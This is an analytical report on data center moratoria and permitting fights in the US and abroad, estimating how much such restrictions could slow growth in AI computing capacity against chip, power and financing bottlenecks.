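Several places abroad restricted data centers years before most American counties did. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 and lifted its pause in January 2022. It then allowed only small additions, starting with about 80 MW for four operators in 2023, and had roughly 1.4 GW of total data center capacity by 2024. Meanwhile, developers built in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, which went from around 10 MW of data centers in 2021 to several hundred megawatts by 2025. Connecting to the grid is also fairly quick in Malaysia, where Thakur puts the wait at under three years.

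Singapore is the best example of displacement, because the restriction was national and the new data centers were built next door in Johor. But the pause doesn't explain all of Johor's growth. Land and electricity are much cheaper there. Demand for AI computing jumped after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, after Singapore had lifted its pause. Chinese companies also rented space in Malaysia, partly because American export rules made it hard to get the best chips at home. Johor would probably have grown without the pause, though perhaps later and by less.

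In Ireland, the grid operator largely stopped offering connections to new data centers around Dublin from about 2022. Thakur's table of waiting times lists connections there as paused until 2030. Yet data centers' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. Companies could keep adding computers at sites that already had a connection. Some developers planned to generate their own power from gas, much as American developers now do. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining demand went to other countries. Dublin's experience suggests that a limit on new sites can take years to reduce growth.

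Amsterdam and a neighbouring municipality paused new data centers in 2019 and 2020. In 2022 the Dutch government blocked new hyperscale sites in most of the country, with exceptions for two areas in the north. Meta dropped its plan for a very large data center at Zeewolde that year after political opposition. Thakur reports that Amsterdam's operating capacity has barely grown since its pause and that only 250 MW is planned there, compared with 1.3 GW in London and 1.2 GW in Frankfurt.

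London and Frankfurt were already major markets and would have attracted projects anyway, so those figures fit the idea that developers went there instead but don't establish it. The Dutch grid is also badly congested. Thakur gives waits of up to ten years for a connection, so many projects would have stalled even without the restrictions. If developers did leave Amsterdam for London or Frankfurt, they faced grid queues of five to seven years in Britain and up to seven in Germany.

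### Whether the rest of the world could replace American sites

Singapore is a city-state with little land, and a developer could leave it and still be a short drive from its customers. But the United States hosts so much of the world's AI compute that other countries would struggle to absorb a substantial part of it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in May 2025 the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters and China had 14%.

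If the United States had lost a tenth of that compute, the rest of the world would have needed about 30% more to make up for it. American developers can't realistically put their most advanced chips in China, and without China the remaining countries would have needed roughly two-thirds more. Johor's growth shows that a small market can multiply its capacity within a few years, but Johor had to absorb only part of one city's demand. A national slowdown in the United States would involve tens of gigawatts.

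Europe could not take on that much soon. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that its large, publicly reported AI data centers together have less computing power than Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for large AI computing sites, but a year later no construction had begun. OpenAI's Stargate project in Britain is on hold because of energy problems, according to Clubic.

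Some governments are trying to speed up permits and grid connections. France has identified four sites near power stations that it says could be connected to the grid almost immediately. Britain hopes that its AI Growth Zones, areas with quicker planning approval, will cut grid connection times by up to five years. Finland already handles several permits at the same time. These countries could attract a project that has lost its American site, especially if they have land and power already available to the developer. Moving there would also give the host government some control over the compute, which the developer may consider a disadvantage.

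Foreign capacity would offset American losses only if developers built more of it than they had already planned. The Abu Dhabi campus and Google's Indian hub would add to the world's compute whether or not American sites were refused. To compensate for a refused American site, a developer would have to enlarge or speed up such a project, and find enough chips and power for the addition by the time the American site would have opened.

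## Which shortage limits compute, and how much a blocked project takes away

AI developers need chips, power, construction workers, money and permission to build, and the scarcest at a given time is the binding constraint. Suppose that in one year chipmakers deliver enough chips to fill 40 GW of data centers, while developers finish 45 GW of powered buildings. Companies can start running 40 GW, and they could still do so if counties had blocked 5 GW of the buildings. Each further gigawatt blocked would reduce the total by 1 GW.

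In practice, both shortages can limit compute in the same year, because one company may lack buildings for its chips while another has space to spare. They could trade, but long contracts make that slow. A company that runs out of space can also put newer chips in the buildings it already has. So losing sites may reduce compute somewhat even in a year when chips are the main limit. If sites are the main limit, the loss may still be smaller than the compute the lost gigawatts would have powered.

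### Six candidates

The inputs also differ in what happens to them after a refusal. When a county turns down a data center, the chips and transformers meant for it still exist.

| Input | In 2027 | In 2029 | After a county refuses a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and memory | Probably the main limit | Easier if new factories open on time | Go to another site |
| Turbines and transformers | Limit some companies | Easier as manufacturers expand | Go to the next buyer |
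| Grid connections | Limit projects that lack one | Probably scarcer | Stay in the same area |
| Labor | Slows construction | Uncertain | Moves to another project |
| Money | Tight for smaller cloud companies | Depends on AI revenue | Goes to another borrower |
| Approved sites | Mostly approved already | Could be the main limit | Lost until a developer wins approval elsewhere |

An advanced AI chip has three parts that are hard to get: the logic that does the computing, the high-bandwidth memory that feeds it data, and the packaging that joins the two. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the scarcest from late 2024 to early 2025, and then memory became the scarcest. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. The three companies that make this memory have sold nearly all they can produce, and large customers have reportedly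 offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix.

Logic chips are becoming scarce too. In 2026 the main AI chips are moving to the 3-nanometer process of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output this year and 86% in 2027, leaving little for phones and laptops. TSMC has to build more factory space before it can install more machines, and in March they expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years. Diverting a quarter of the smartphone industry's 3-nanometer wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's newest GPUs, but those would also need memory.

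In June, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that customers wanted more than the company could supply and that "we are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). By October, TSMC still could not meet demand for packaging. It had also sent a team to the United States to check whether cloud companies were finishing their data centers and getting power for them. TSMC has good reason to check, since it would be left with expensive factories if its customers had nowhere to put the chips. The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews reports that Wei called the results positive, but he was speaking to investors, who wanted to hear that demand was safe.

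Elon Musk disagrees. He told SpaceX's investors in October that power, cooling and infrastructure limit AI more than chips do, and that some gas turbine parts are 12 to 18 months late (Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips*). SpaceX builds unusually fast and relies heavily on its own turbines, so it may run into a power shortage before its competitors do. Musk is also planning a chip factory, Terafab, so he presumably doesn't expect chips to stay plentiful. He hopes the factory will start volume production in the second half of 2028 (Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges*, 2026).

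The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026) collects similar warnings. Goldman Sachs estimates that developers may complete only half of planned data center capacity in the near term, and a Bloomberg columnist thinks AI companies could end up with more chips than they can install. In November, suppliers were not yet reporting the loss of orders that a widespread surplus of unused chips should cause. The memory maker Micron had already contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for fiscal 2027, and AMD said demand for its AI systems exceeded supply (Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*). These reports don't rule out a surplus, since a company can keep ordering chips while earlier ones sit in a warehouse.

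A single small electrical part can delay a data center. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that one component of large transformers, made by Reinhausen, takes three to five years to arrive. Chinese manufacturers have filled some of the gaps in supply, and American buyers now order transformers while still planning a site.

Construction workers are also scarce. An industry survey found that labor shortages are the leading cause of construction delays, and data centers compete with every other kind of building for electricians, according to EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*. Hunt Electric, a Minnesota contractor, is wiring the state's first hyperscale data center while another it won is on hold because of local opposition. If electricians are the limiting shortage, pausing one project may free them to finish another sooner.

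Brian Strawberry, chief economist at FMI Corporation, told EC&M that power was the main obstacle. He finds power hard to separate from permitting, because residents mostly object to electricity rates and strain on the grid. He said a moratorium and a ten-year wait for a grid connection "look the same" to a developer. But a moratorium can leave a county's spare power unused, whereas if a customer drops out of a long queue, others will use the power.

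### Whether the money will run out

In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion data center plan. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan (*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026). Investors had agreed to provide much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

The largest loan, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a supplier that profits when customers install more of these chips, will cover most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection and charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Another $15.2 billion is for building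 five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power, and Google has promised to cover part of the rent if the tenant defaults.

Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the main limit on compute in the near term. One case with two very rich guarantors doesn't show that everyone can borrow. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October that capital was scarce. The Information's report on a panel of executives from smaller cloud companies has a heading that describes capital as the real bottleneck. These companies are under more strain than the hyperscalers. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026, and the net debt of another cloud company, IREN, rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion, according to Fakti.bg. Epoch AI calculated in June that even the hyperscalers were on course to be spending more on investment by the third quarter than their operations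 brought in. Money could therefore become the main limit if AI revenue disappoints.

The Anthropic loans also show why approved sites have value. The developers brought land, power and permits, and Epoch AI stresses that an empty field can't replace such a site. A county that withholds a permit can keep a project from reaching lenders who would have financed it.

### Why 2029 could be different

The evidence suggests that chips and memory will be the main limits on compute in 2027, with power equipment a close second for some companies. New refusals matter little for that year because developers already have approval for most of the capacity that Rystad expects them to open in 2027–28.

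By 2029 more chips should be available. TSMC plans to start production at a new 3-nanometer factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter of that year, and at further factories in Taiwan and Japan in 2028. Observer reports that TSMC expects to more than double its capacity for 2-nanometer chips in 2027. Hitachi Energy expects to open a transformer plant in Virginia in 2028. But SemiAnalysis expects the American grid to have no room for new large customers by 2027. If factories expand on schedule while counties keep refusing data centers, approved sites with power could become the scarcest input.

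Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned in November that chips could become plentiful. He said several chipmakers were planning their expansion around orders from the same few AI companies, which are limited in how fast they can open new data centers.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects chips, rather than data centers or power, to limit compute. In *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, upcurious explains his argument that data centers and power have simpler supply chains than chips, so companies can expand them more easily when they run short. Epoch AI's estimates of build times support this, with four to five years for a new cutting-edge chip factory and one to three for a very large data center. A company that discovers a shortage of data centers in 2027 can still fix it by 2029, but a chip factory started in 2027 would not be ready by then. However, data centers lose most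 of this speed advantage where opposition adds several years of permitting before construction.

### How much capacity a refusal removes

If approved sites do limit the total, the capacity lost by a given date is:

**capacity lost = capacity blocked × chance of completion by that date × share not replaced by that date**

The table below assumes that developers cancel 3.5 GW of projects in one quarter. This is roughly the lower estimate for Data Center Watch's early 2026 total, treating every project in it as cancelled. The chances and shares are illustrative, since nobody has measured either. The last column compares the loss with the 50 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the industry to add in 2027, a figure that is probably worldwide.

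| What was blocked | Chance of completion | Share not replaced | Capacity lost | Compared with 50 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly speculative projects, easily replaced | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 GW | 0.6% |
| Solid projects, hard to replace | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 GW | 4.5% |
| Solid projects of a company with other sites | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 GW | 1.1% |
| Long shots that nobody replaces | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 GW | 0.6% |

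Against the roughly 30 GW that the United States may add in 2027, the first two losses would be about 1% and 7.5%.

The last two rows may be more realistic than the second. Companies likely to finish a project usually have the money and land to replace it, and a developer with neither was unlikely to finish anyway. The loss is large only when a project that was likely to be finished can't move, as with Project Jupiter's finished buildings in New Mexico.

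The capacity lost also depends on the year in which it is measured. A project refused in 2026 would hardly ever have opened by 2027, so the comparison with that year's additions only gives a sense of scale. By 2029 the project would have had a fair chance of opening, and its replacement may not be ready. By 2032 the replacement probably will be. If the chances that the project would have opened by those three years were 0.05, 0.5 and 0.6, and the shares of its capacity not yet replaced were 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1 (all made-up numbers), blocking the same 3.5 GW would reduce capacity by 0.2 GW in 2027, 1.1 GW in 2029 and 0.2 GW in 2032.

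One quarter's cancellations are therefore a small loss on almost any assumptions. Four such quarters would block 14 GW. If both numbers are 0.8, that removes 9 GW, or 15% of the roughly 59 GW that SemiAnalysis's growth path implies the US will add in 2029. If both are 0.3, it removes 1.3 GW, or about 2%. Most of the disagreement about local opposition is about the values of these two numbers.

### From a shortfall to a delay

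A percentage is hard to interpret in an industry that grows this fast. It helps to ask how long the industry needs to grow to make up the difference. If total capacity doubles at a steady rate, the lag behind the trend is:

**lag = doubling time × log2(1/(1 − shortfall))**

An industry with half the capacity it would otherwise have is one doubling behind. With 10% less, it is 0.15 of a doubling behind.

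| Shortfall in total capacity | Lag if capacity doubles every 7 months | Every 9 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 months | 0.3 months | 0.3 months |
| 10% | 1.1 months | 1.4 months | 1.5 months |
| 25% | 2.9 months | 3.7 months | 4.2 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 9 months | 10 months |

The 10-month figure is Epoch's doubling time for the power of the largest single site, and the world's total AI computing capacity may grow at a different rate. Epoch fitted a trend to quarterly chip sales and found that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months (Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). More recently, Epoch estimated that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If additions keep growing at that pace, growth in the total will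 slow to match it.

Both of those figures measure computing power, which grows faster than electrical power. The total in gigawatts is less certain. Epoch's database lists sites with 20.4 GW, which Epoch estimates hold 45% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the other sites get similar performance per watt, that suggests a total of about 45 GW. Adding another 50 GW in 2027 would bring the total to about 95 GW, a doubling time of roughly 11 months, so 10 months is a reasonable approximation for power.

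A shortfall reduces total capacity by a smaller percentage than it reduces that year's additions. If the industry added 45 GW in 2027 instead of 50 GW, additions would be 10% lower but the total would be only about 5% lower, a delay of a little over three weeks. Losing 2.2 GW would reduce the total by 2.4%, or about ten days of growth. Losing 0.3 GW would delay growth by a day or two.

A constant percentage shortfall produces a constant lag. If opposition kept total capacity 10% below trend for a decade, developers would stay about six weeks behind the whole time. They would fall further behind only if capacity grew more slowly than the trend. Longer waits for permits could slow growth in this way by changing how companies invest.

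### How longer lead times slow investment

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in compute would slow because larger investments take longer to carry out. The lead time, from planning a project to deploying the resulting AI model, was close to zero when developers could rent a few thousand chips. It was about half a year when they had to buy tens of thousands, and one to two years when they needed a new data center. Investments of around $300 billion would require new chip factories. Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

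Investors commit money in stages and are unlikely to put in a trillion dollars before they know whether the last hundred billion paid off. A longer lead time therefore delays the next investment decision as well as the current project. Epoch illustrated this with OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Lengthening lead times would delay that to about 2035.

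Added permitting time would work in the same way. A company might make each round of investment five times as large as the last and wait for the results before starting the next. If a round takes two years, the company's compute grows 2.2 times a year and is 25 times as large after four years. With a single six-month delay, it would be about 17 times as large. But if permits add six months to every round, it would be only 13 times as large, and its doubling time would rise from about 10 months to 13. With a full extra year per round, it would be 8.5 times as large. These figures are again illustrative, but they show that a modest delay can halve the expected compute if it recurs.

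Real companies don't wait that long. Anthropic's lenders committed tens of billions of dollars before seeing much of the revenue. Huang said in August that OpenAI had committed to 12 GW by 2030, which would cost as much as $600 billion at his estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. Epoch itself noted that investors might see signs of success before deployment, that xAI had built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and that a tenfold increase might add only four months.

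Companies can apply for permits before they have raised the money, which is the most important objection to the claim that local opposition slows investment. A hyperscaler that expects a county to take three years to approve a project can apply three years early, while its current data centers are still under construction. The extra permitting time then costs it money for lawyers and land options, but need not slow its investment. Planning ahead is harder when nobody can predict the vote. The company has to pursue more sites than it needs, and if too many of them fail at the same time, the next round of investment has to wait.

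## Whether statewide and national restrictions can close the alternatives

A company with several sites can cope with one county's refusal, but it has a bigger problem if all its sites in a state stop at once. A county that refuses a data center can't keep the company out of the next county, and it usually has no say over federal land. A state government can block both options. It can also stop data centers from generating their own power behind the meter by withholding air permits for private power plants. So the effect of opposition on total compute depends heavily on which states restrict data centers, and for how long.

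### Why a few states matter most

Texas has about a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Only Virginia, which holds 12% of Bernstein's pipeline, has more data centers in operation. Atlanta had more capacity under construction in mid-2026 than any other American market, and Ohio is the planned site of a large campus for OpenAI.

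If some states block new data centers, the others have to make up the lost capacity to keep the national total the same. Losing a hundred rural counties that together hold 1% of planned capacity would add about 1% to what the rest of the country has to build. Losing Texas would add a third, and losing both Texas and Virginia would add nearly 60%, assuming CNN's share for Texas and Bernstein's for Virginia are comparable. Many planned projects will fail anyway, so the real burden would be smaller. But developers would all be looking for land with power at the same time, in fewer states.

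No one appears to have measured how much planned capacity the existing moratoria cover nationwide. The partial figures are mostly small. SemiAnalysis found only early-stage projects in four Indiana counties with moratoria. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Boise, Idaho, banned what its mayor calls "mega data centers" in November, although it had no applications for any. Bernstein's 38 GW of stranded capacity is the closest figure to a national total, but it includes many projects that stalled without a moratorium.

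Counties can sometimes close much of a state to data centers without the state government's help. The newsletter mikethunderphillips, citing the news site Maryland Matters, reports that 13 of Maryland's 23 counties have adopted some form of moratorium and that Harford County has banned data centers outright. Frederick County, one of those with a moratorium, is across the Potomac River from Loudoun County, Virginia, and is an obvious place for developers to look for land after losing a site in Loudoun. Its moratorium lasts only until the end of 2026.

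Texas counties have less power to restrict data centers. Hood County's commissioners rejected a proposed ban after a state senator threatened legal action and told them they had no authority to adopt one, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Hill County adopted a pause anyway in May, apparently the first in Texas (Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026)). The governor and legislature therefore matter much more than county boards in Texas, the state with the most planned capacity.

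Three states came close to a general pause in 2026 or adopted one:

| Measure | What it stops | What it exempts | Duration | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, LD 307 | State and local approvals at 20 MW or more | Smaller sites | Until late 2027 | Vetoed in April |
| New York, governor's order | State environmental permits at 50 MW or more | Smaller sites | Up to one year | In force since July 14 |
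| New York, legislature's bill | State environmental permits at 20 MW or more | Smaller sites and projects under construction | One year | Awaiting the governor |
| Texas, grid connections | Approval of new connections | Sites that don't need the grid | Until the audit is complete | Audit report due December 10 |
| Texas, permits | State permits for data centers | No exemption reported | September 21 to November 16 | Ended |
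| Texas, governor-elect's pledge | All new data center approvals | Probably projects already approved | Until the legislature passes protections | Could begin on January 19 |

### Maine and New York

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium on large data centers. The House approved it 79 to 62 and the Senate 21 to 13, with opposition mostly from Republicans, according to Grist's *Maine presses pause on large data centers*. The moratorium's 20 MW threshold was low, since fewer than 200 of Nvidia's standard AI racks would draw that much power.

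Governor Janet Mills vetoed Maine's data center moratorium on April 24. She was willing to accept a pause but wanted an exemption for a $550 million data center in Jay, a former mill town that she said "needs those jobs". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that she also signed a law excluding data centers from one of the state's tax incentive programs. The moratorium would probably have had little effect on AI developers, because Maine had attracted only about ten data centers, none of them hyperscale. But Grist reports that one opponent in the state Senate warned it would delay or cancel major projects, including those under discussion in Jay and Sanford.

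Even a failed bill can affect where companies look. Tracey Hyatt Bosman, a consultant who helps them choose sites, called proposed restrictions "a red flag" and said that they narrow the search (Broadband Breakfast's *Maine Set to Become First State to Halt New AI Data Centers* (2026)). If companies generally react this way, a state will lose some capacity before its legislature votes, though most of it would move elsewhere.

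New York's pause was the first to take effect statewide. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order halts environmental permits and directs the state's environmental department to determine rules for large data centers, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Her staff said she chose an order because it was the fastest option, while she continued to negotiate with the legislature (Axios, *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, 2026).

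The legislature had already passed its own bill, which would cover smaller data centers but exempt any project that has started construction (Greenberg Traurig, *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*). On December 2, supporters were still urging Hochul to sign stricter legislation (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

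New York's grid operator was reviewing 24 data center proposals totaling 9 GW when the legislature passed its bill, according to Gadget Review's *New York Bans New Data Centers For One Year*. SemiAnalysis estimates that the state's pause delays nearly 1 GW. The two figures are consistent if most of the proposals were speculative or several years from needing permits. Some developers may lose less than a year, because the order covers state permits and they can presumably continue with zoning hearings and grid studies during the pause.

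### Texas

Texas's restrictions were harder to dismiss than New York's order, which could be seen as the act of a liberal state with few projects to lose. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had welcomed the industry. His directives in August and September stopped new grid connections and then state permits. They set no end date and tied the pause to an audit by the grid operator ERCOT (Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026)).

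ERCOT was already planning to audit several data center proposals before Abbott intervened. His order changed the timetable and added requirements, and officials expected to examine up to 300 projects, most of them data centers (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). By November 5 the number had grown to 465, and 93% had answered ERCOT's questions on topics such as water, power, tax breaks and effects on neighbours, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The state utility commission plans to discuss the findings on December 17.

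The audit could help serious developers. Kern reports that requests in ERCOT's queue for large customers have grown to 474 GW, and that the commission's chairman expects much of it never to materialise. If the state uses the audit answers to remove speculative requests, the remaining projects may connect sooner. Some policy watchers doubted from the start that the audit would slow the industry much (Cobler 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics*).

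Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a stricter pause. She takes office on January 19 and wants to block all data center approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. How long the pause lasts will depend on negotiations with lawmakers and how far a governor's legal authority extends, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026). During the campaign, she argued that Abbott could impose a moratorium immediately by emergency executive order (Gina for Texas' *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026)), but no one has tested that claim in court.

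Hinojosa has since said she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, which gives developers a strong reason to get permits before she takes office. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says its members will keep building, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026).

Senator Charles Perry's bill, SB 338, might end the pause. It has a majority of the state Senate as authors and would set rules for cooling, water reporting, grid use and tax abatements from September 1, 2027 (Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*). If Hinojosa accepts the bill and lifts her pause when the rules take effect, the outcome would resemble Rystad's scenario in which a pause to September 2027 delays about 3 GW.

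The pause could last much longer if the governor and legislature disagree. The Texas legislature normally meets for only 140 days every two years, so if they fail to agree in the spring of 2027, the pause could last until 2029 unless Hinojosa calls a special session. Rystad's figure of more than 10 GW is based on a pause of only one further year. A pause until 2029 would most affect the capacity planned for 2029–30, since most of it doesn't have approval yet.

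### Virginia, Georgia and Ohio

Lawmakers in Virginia and Georgia introduced temporary bans in early 2026, but neither state enacted one. Georgia's House Bill 1012 would have prevented counties and cities from issuing construction permits for new data centers until March 1, 2027. It would have exempted approvals issued before July 1, 2026 (The Star's *A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026)), so developers would have had several months to obtain them.

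A campaign in Ohio tried to amend the state constitution to permanently ban new data centers with peak loads above 25 MW. It needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1 to reach the November ballot, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026). Reports of the November results mention only local measures, so the proposal apparently didn't reach the ballot. It may still have the largest potential effect on compute of any single-state proposal outside Texas, because a legislature can't let a constitutional ban expire.

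Other governors have discouraged data centers without blocking them statewide. Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro announced in August that data centers would no longer get priority for permits (Fortune (2026)). JB Pritzker of Illinois paused tax exemptions for new proposals, while Virginia's Abigail Spanberger and Michigan's Gretchen Whitmer face divisions within their party (E&E News' *Democratic governors chafe as calls grow louder to reject data centers*). Whitmer has said she opposes blocking data centers. The Carnegie Endowment's model suggests that a six-month delay costs a developer slightly more than losing a tax break.

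### The November elections

Voters had decided 47 local measures on data centers in 2026 by November 4, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control. Greenwood takes this count from Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections. Some voters approved new restrictions, and others rejected proposals that would have encouraged construction. There were at least 50 such measures in 13 states, and 41 of them were scheduled for the general election on November 3.

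The result shows how rarely data centers win a public vote, but the places that voted are not a random sample, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have organised or officials expect a fight. Ballotpedia's count also doesn't show how much capacity the measures affect. Polls give a better idea of opinion elsewhere. *Technology Injunctions*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, cites a survey taken after the election in which 76% of respondents said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

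Several cities acted soon afterwards. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 30, 2027. In Memphis, home of Colossus 2, the council had adopted a 135-day pause in October after a tied vote defeated an 18-month version. The city is now working on permanent rules, which could matter more than the pause because SpaceX has kept expanding there.

The new governors may have more influence than the ballot measures. Besides Hinojosa, Governor-elect Deb Haaland of New Mexico has promised a pause on new large data centers. Governor-elect Phil Weiser of Colorado has promised to sign regulation, though not necessarily a ban. Legislators there are drafting a moratorium on hyperscale data centers for 2027 but also considering tax incentives to attract the industry, and at least 18 municipalities already have pauses (Focal News' *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026)).

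According to the headline of a Rystad analysis, Democrats are about to run 77% of America's data center pipeline. That makes wider restrictions possible, but the Democratic governors elected in 2025 have not imposed statewide pauses. In November of that year, Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey and seats on Georgia's utility commission, and *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) linked those results to data centers. Neither Virginia's Abigail Spanberger nor New Jersey's Mikie Sherrill has since paused construction statewide, though Sherrill introduced standards to protect the environment and electricity customers. Governors also hear from construction unions and from towns that want the tax revenue, which makes conditions on new data centers an easier choice than a ban.

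### A national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would immediately halt new AI data centers with a peak load above 20 MW that use high-performance racks or liquid cooling, along with facilities for developing or running AI models at scale. The pause would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation, a much broader condition than resolving the usual complaints about water and electricity bills.

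A national law against new data center construction would close every domestic alternative, including federal land. It would have little effect on compute in 2027, because companies could presumably keep upgrading the chips in existing buildings. The loss could be large by 2029, because Rystad expects about 49 GW to open in the United States in 2029–30 and much of that capacity has yet to start construction. Foreign sites could not replace that capacity in time.

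The bill has very little chance of becoming law soon. Brookings reports that it has little support in Congress, where members of both parties worry about losing ground to China. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, is a potentially important ally. He has called for a national moratorium and would normally become the committee's chairman when Democrats take control of the House in January. But President Trump strongly supports data centers and could veto the bill, in which case supporters would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to enact it before his term ends in January 2029.

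### Whether Washington can override states and counties

Congress could probably use its power to regulate interstate commerce to pass a data center law that overrides conflicting state and local rules. It has done something similar for gas pipelines, whose owners can condemn land once they have a federal certificate. No equivalent law exists for data centers. A president can speed up federal permits by executive order but cannot order a county to rezone land.

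The administration's actions so far fit within those limits. Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits instructs federal agencies, not states. The Commerce Department has explored data center guidance that each state could choose whether to use (Saxena, 2026, *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*). At a November event where the guidance was discussed, an AT&T executive called for federal permitting rules that would override conflicting state requirements.

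On November 19, the Senate passed the bipartisan bill to speed up federal permits and sent it to the House, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. If the House doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to start again. The bill would help a project that has local approval but is waiting for power. Nothing in AP's account suggests that it would overturn a county's zoning decision or a state moratorium.

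Washington's better-known attempts to override the states target a different kind of law, one that regulates AI systems and their developers, as Colorado's AI Act does. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement arguing that federal rules override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the main attempts is a statute. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would block some state requirements on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but the article describes no provisions on land or power.

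States can also override their own counties, as Virginia and Pennsylvania do by prohibiting local moratoria. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that more states are unlikely to do this. State laws have overridden local limits on housing, but data centers are far less popular than housing. Legislators who vote to force a data center on a town take on the anger that the county board would otherwise face.

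Trump has mostly tried persuasion. He has said he'll work with states that want data centers, and in November he urged communities to demand payment from developers instead of refusing to host them. But on the same occasion he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. He gave no details and admitted that he hadn't yet told his own officials. The tax would be hard to reconcile with the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi that his administration helped to announce. If he imposed it while more states closed to data centers, the federal government would be blocking construction abroad, one of the industry's ways around local opposition.

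### Whether better terms could stop the spread

Companies can afford to offer communities a lot. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, delaying a data center by a year costs more than doubling its electricity price. A hyperscaler should therefore be willing to pay much more for power, or give up a tax break, if that reliably saved it a year. AP reports that technology companies are now promising to take fewer subsidies, keep fewer secrets and give more money to the communities that accept them.

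Some lawmakers want to make such terms compulsory. A New Jersey bill would require data centers using more than 100 MW to cover at least 85% of their service costs for ten years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Brookings argues that companies' voluntary pledges are not enough and recommends both rules that protect electricity customers and agreements that guarantee benefits to the community. Doug Kelly, who leads the industry-aligned American Edge Project, argues that a community loses its bargaining power if it bans data centers outright.

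Maine's governor vetoed a statewide data center ban on behalf of Jay, a former mill town that needed work and wanted a data center. Richer places may value a data center less. Loudoun County, Virginia, projects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centers, but Saxena reports that the money hasn't won residents over.

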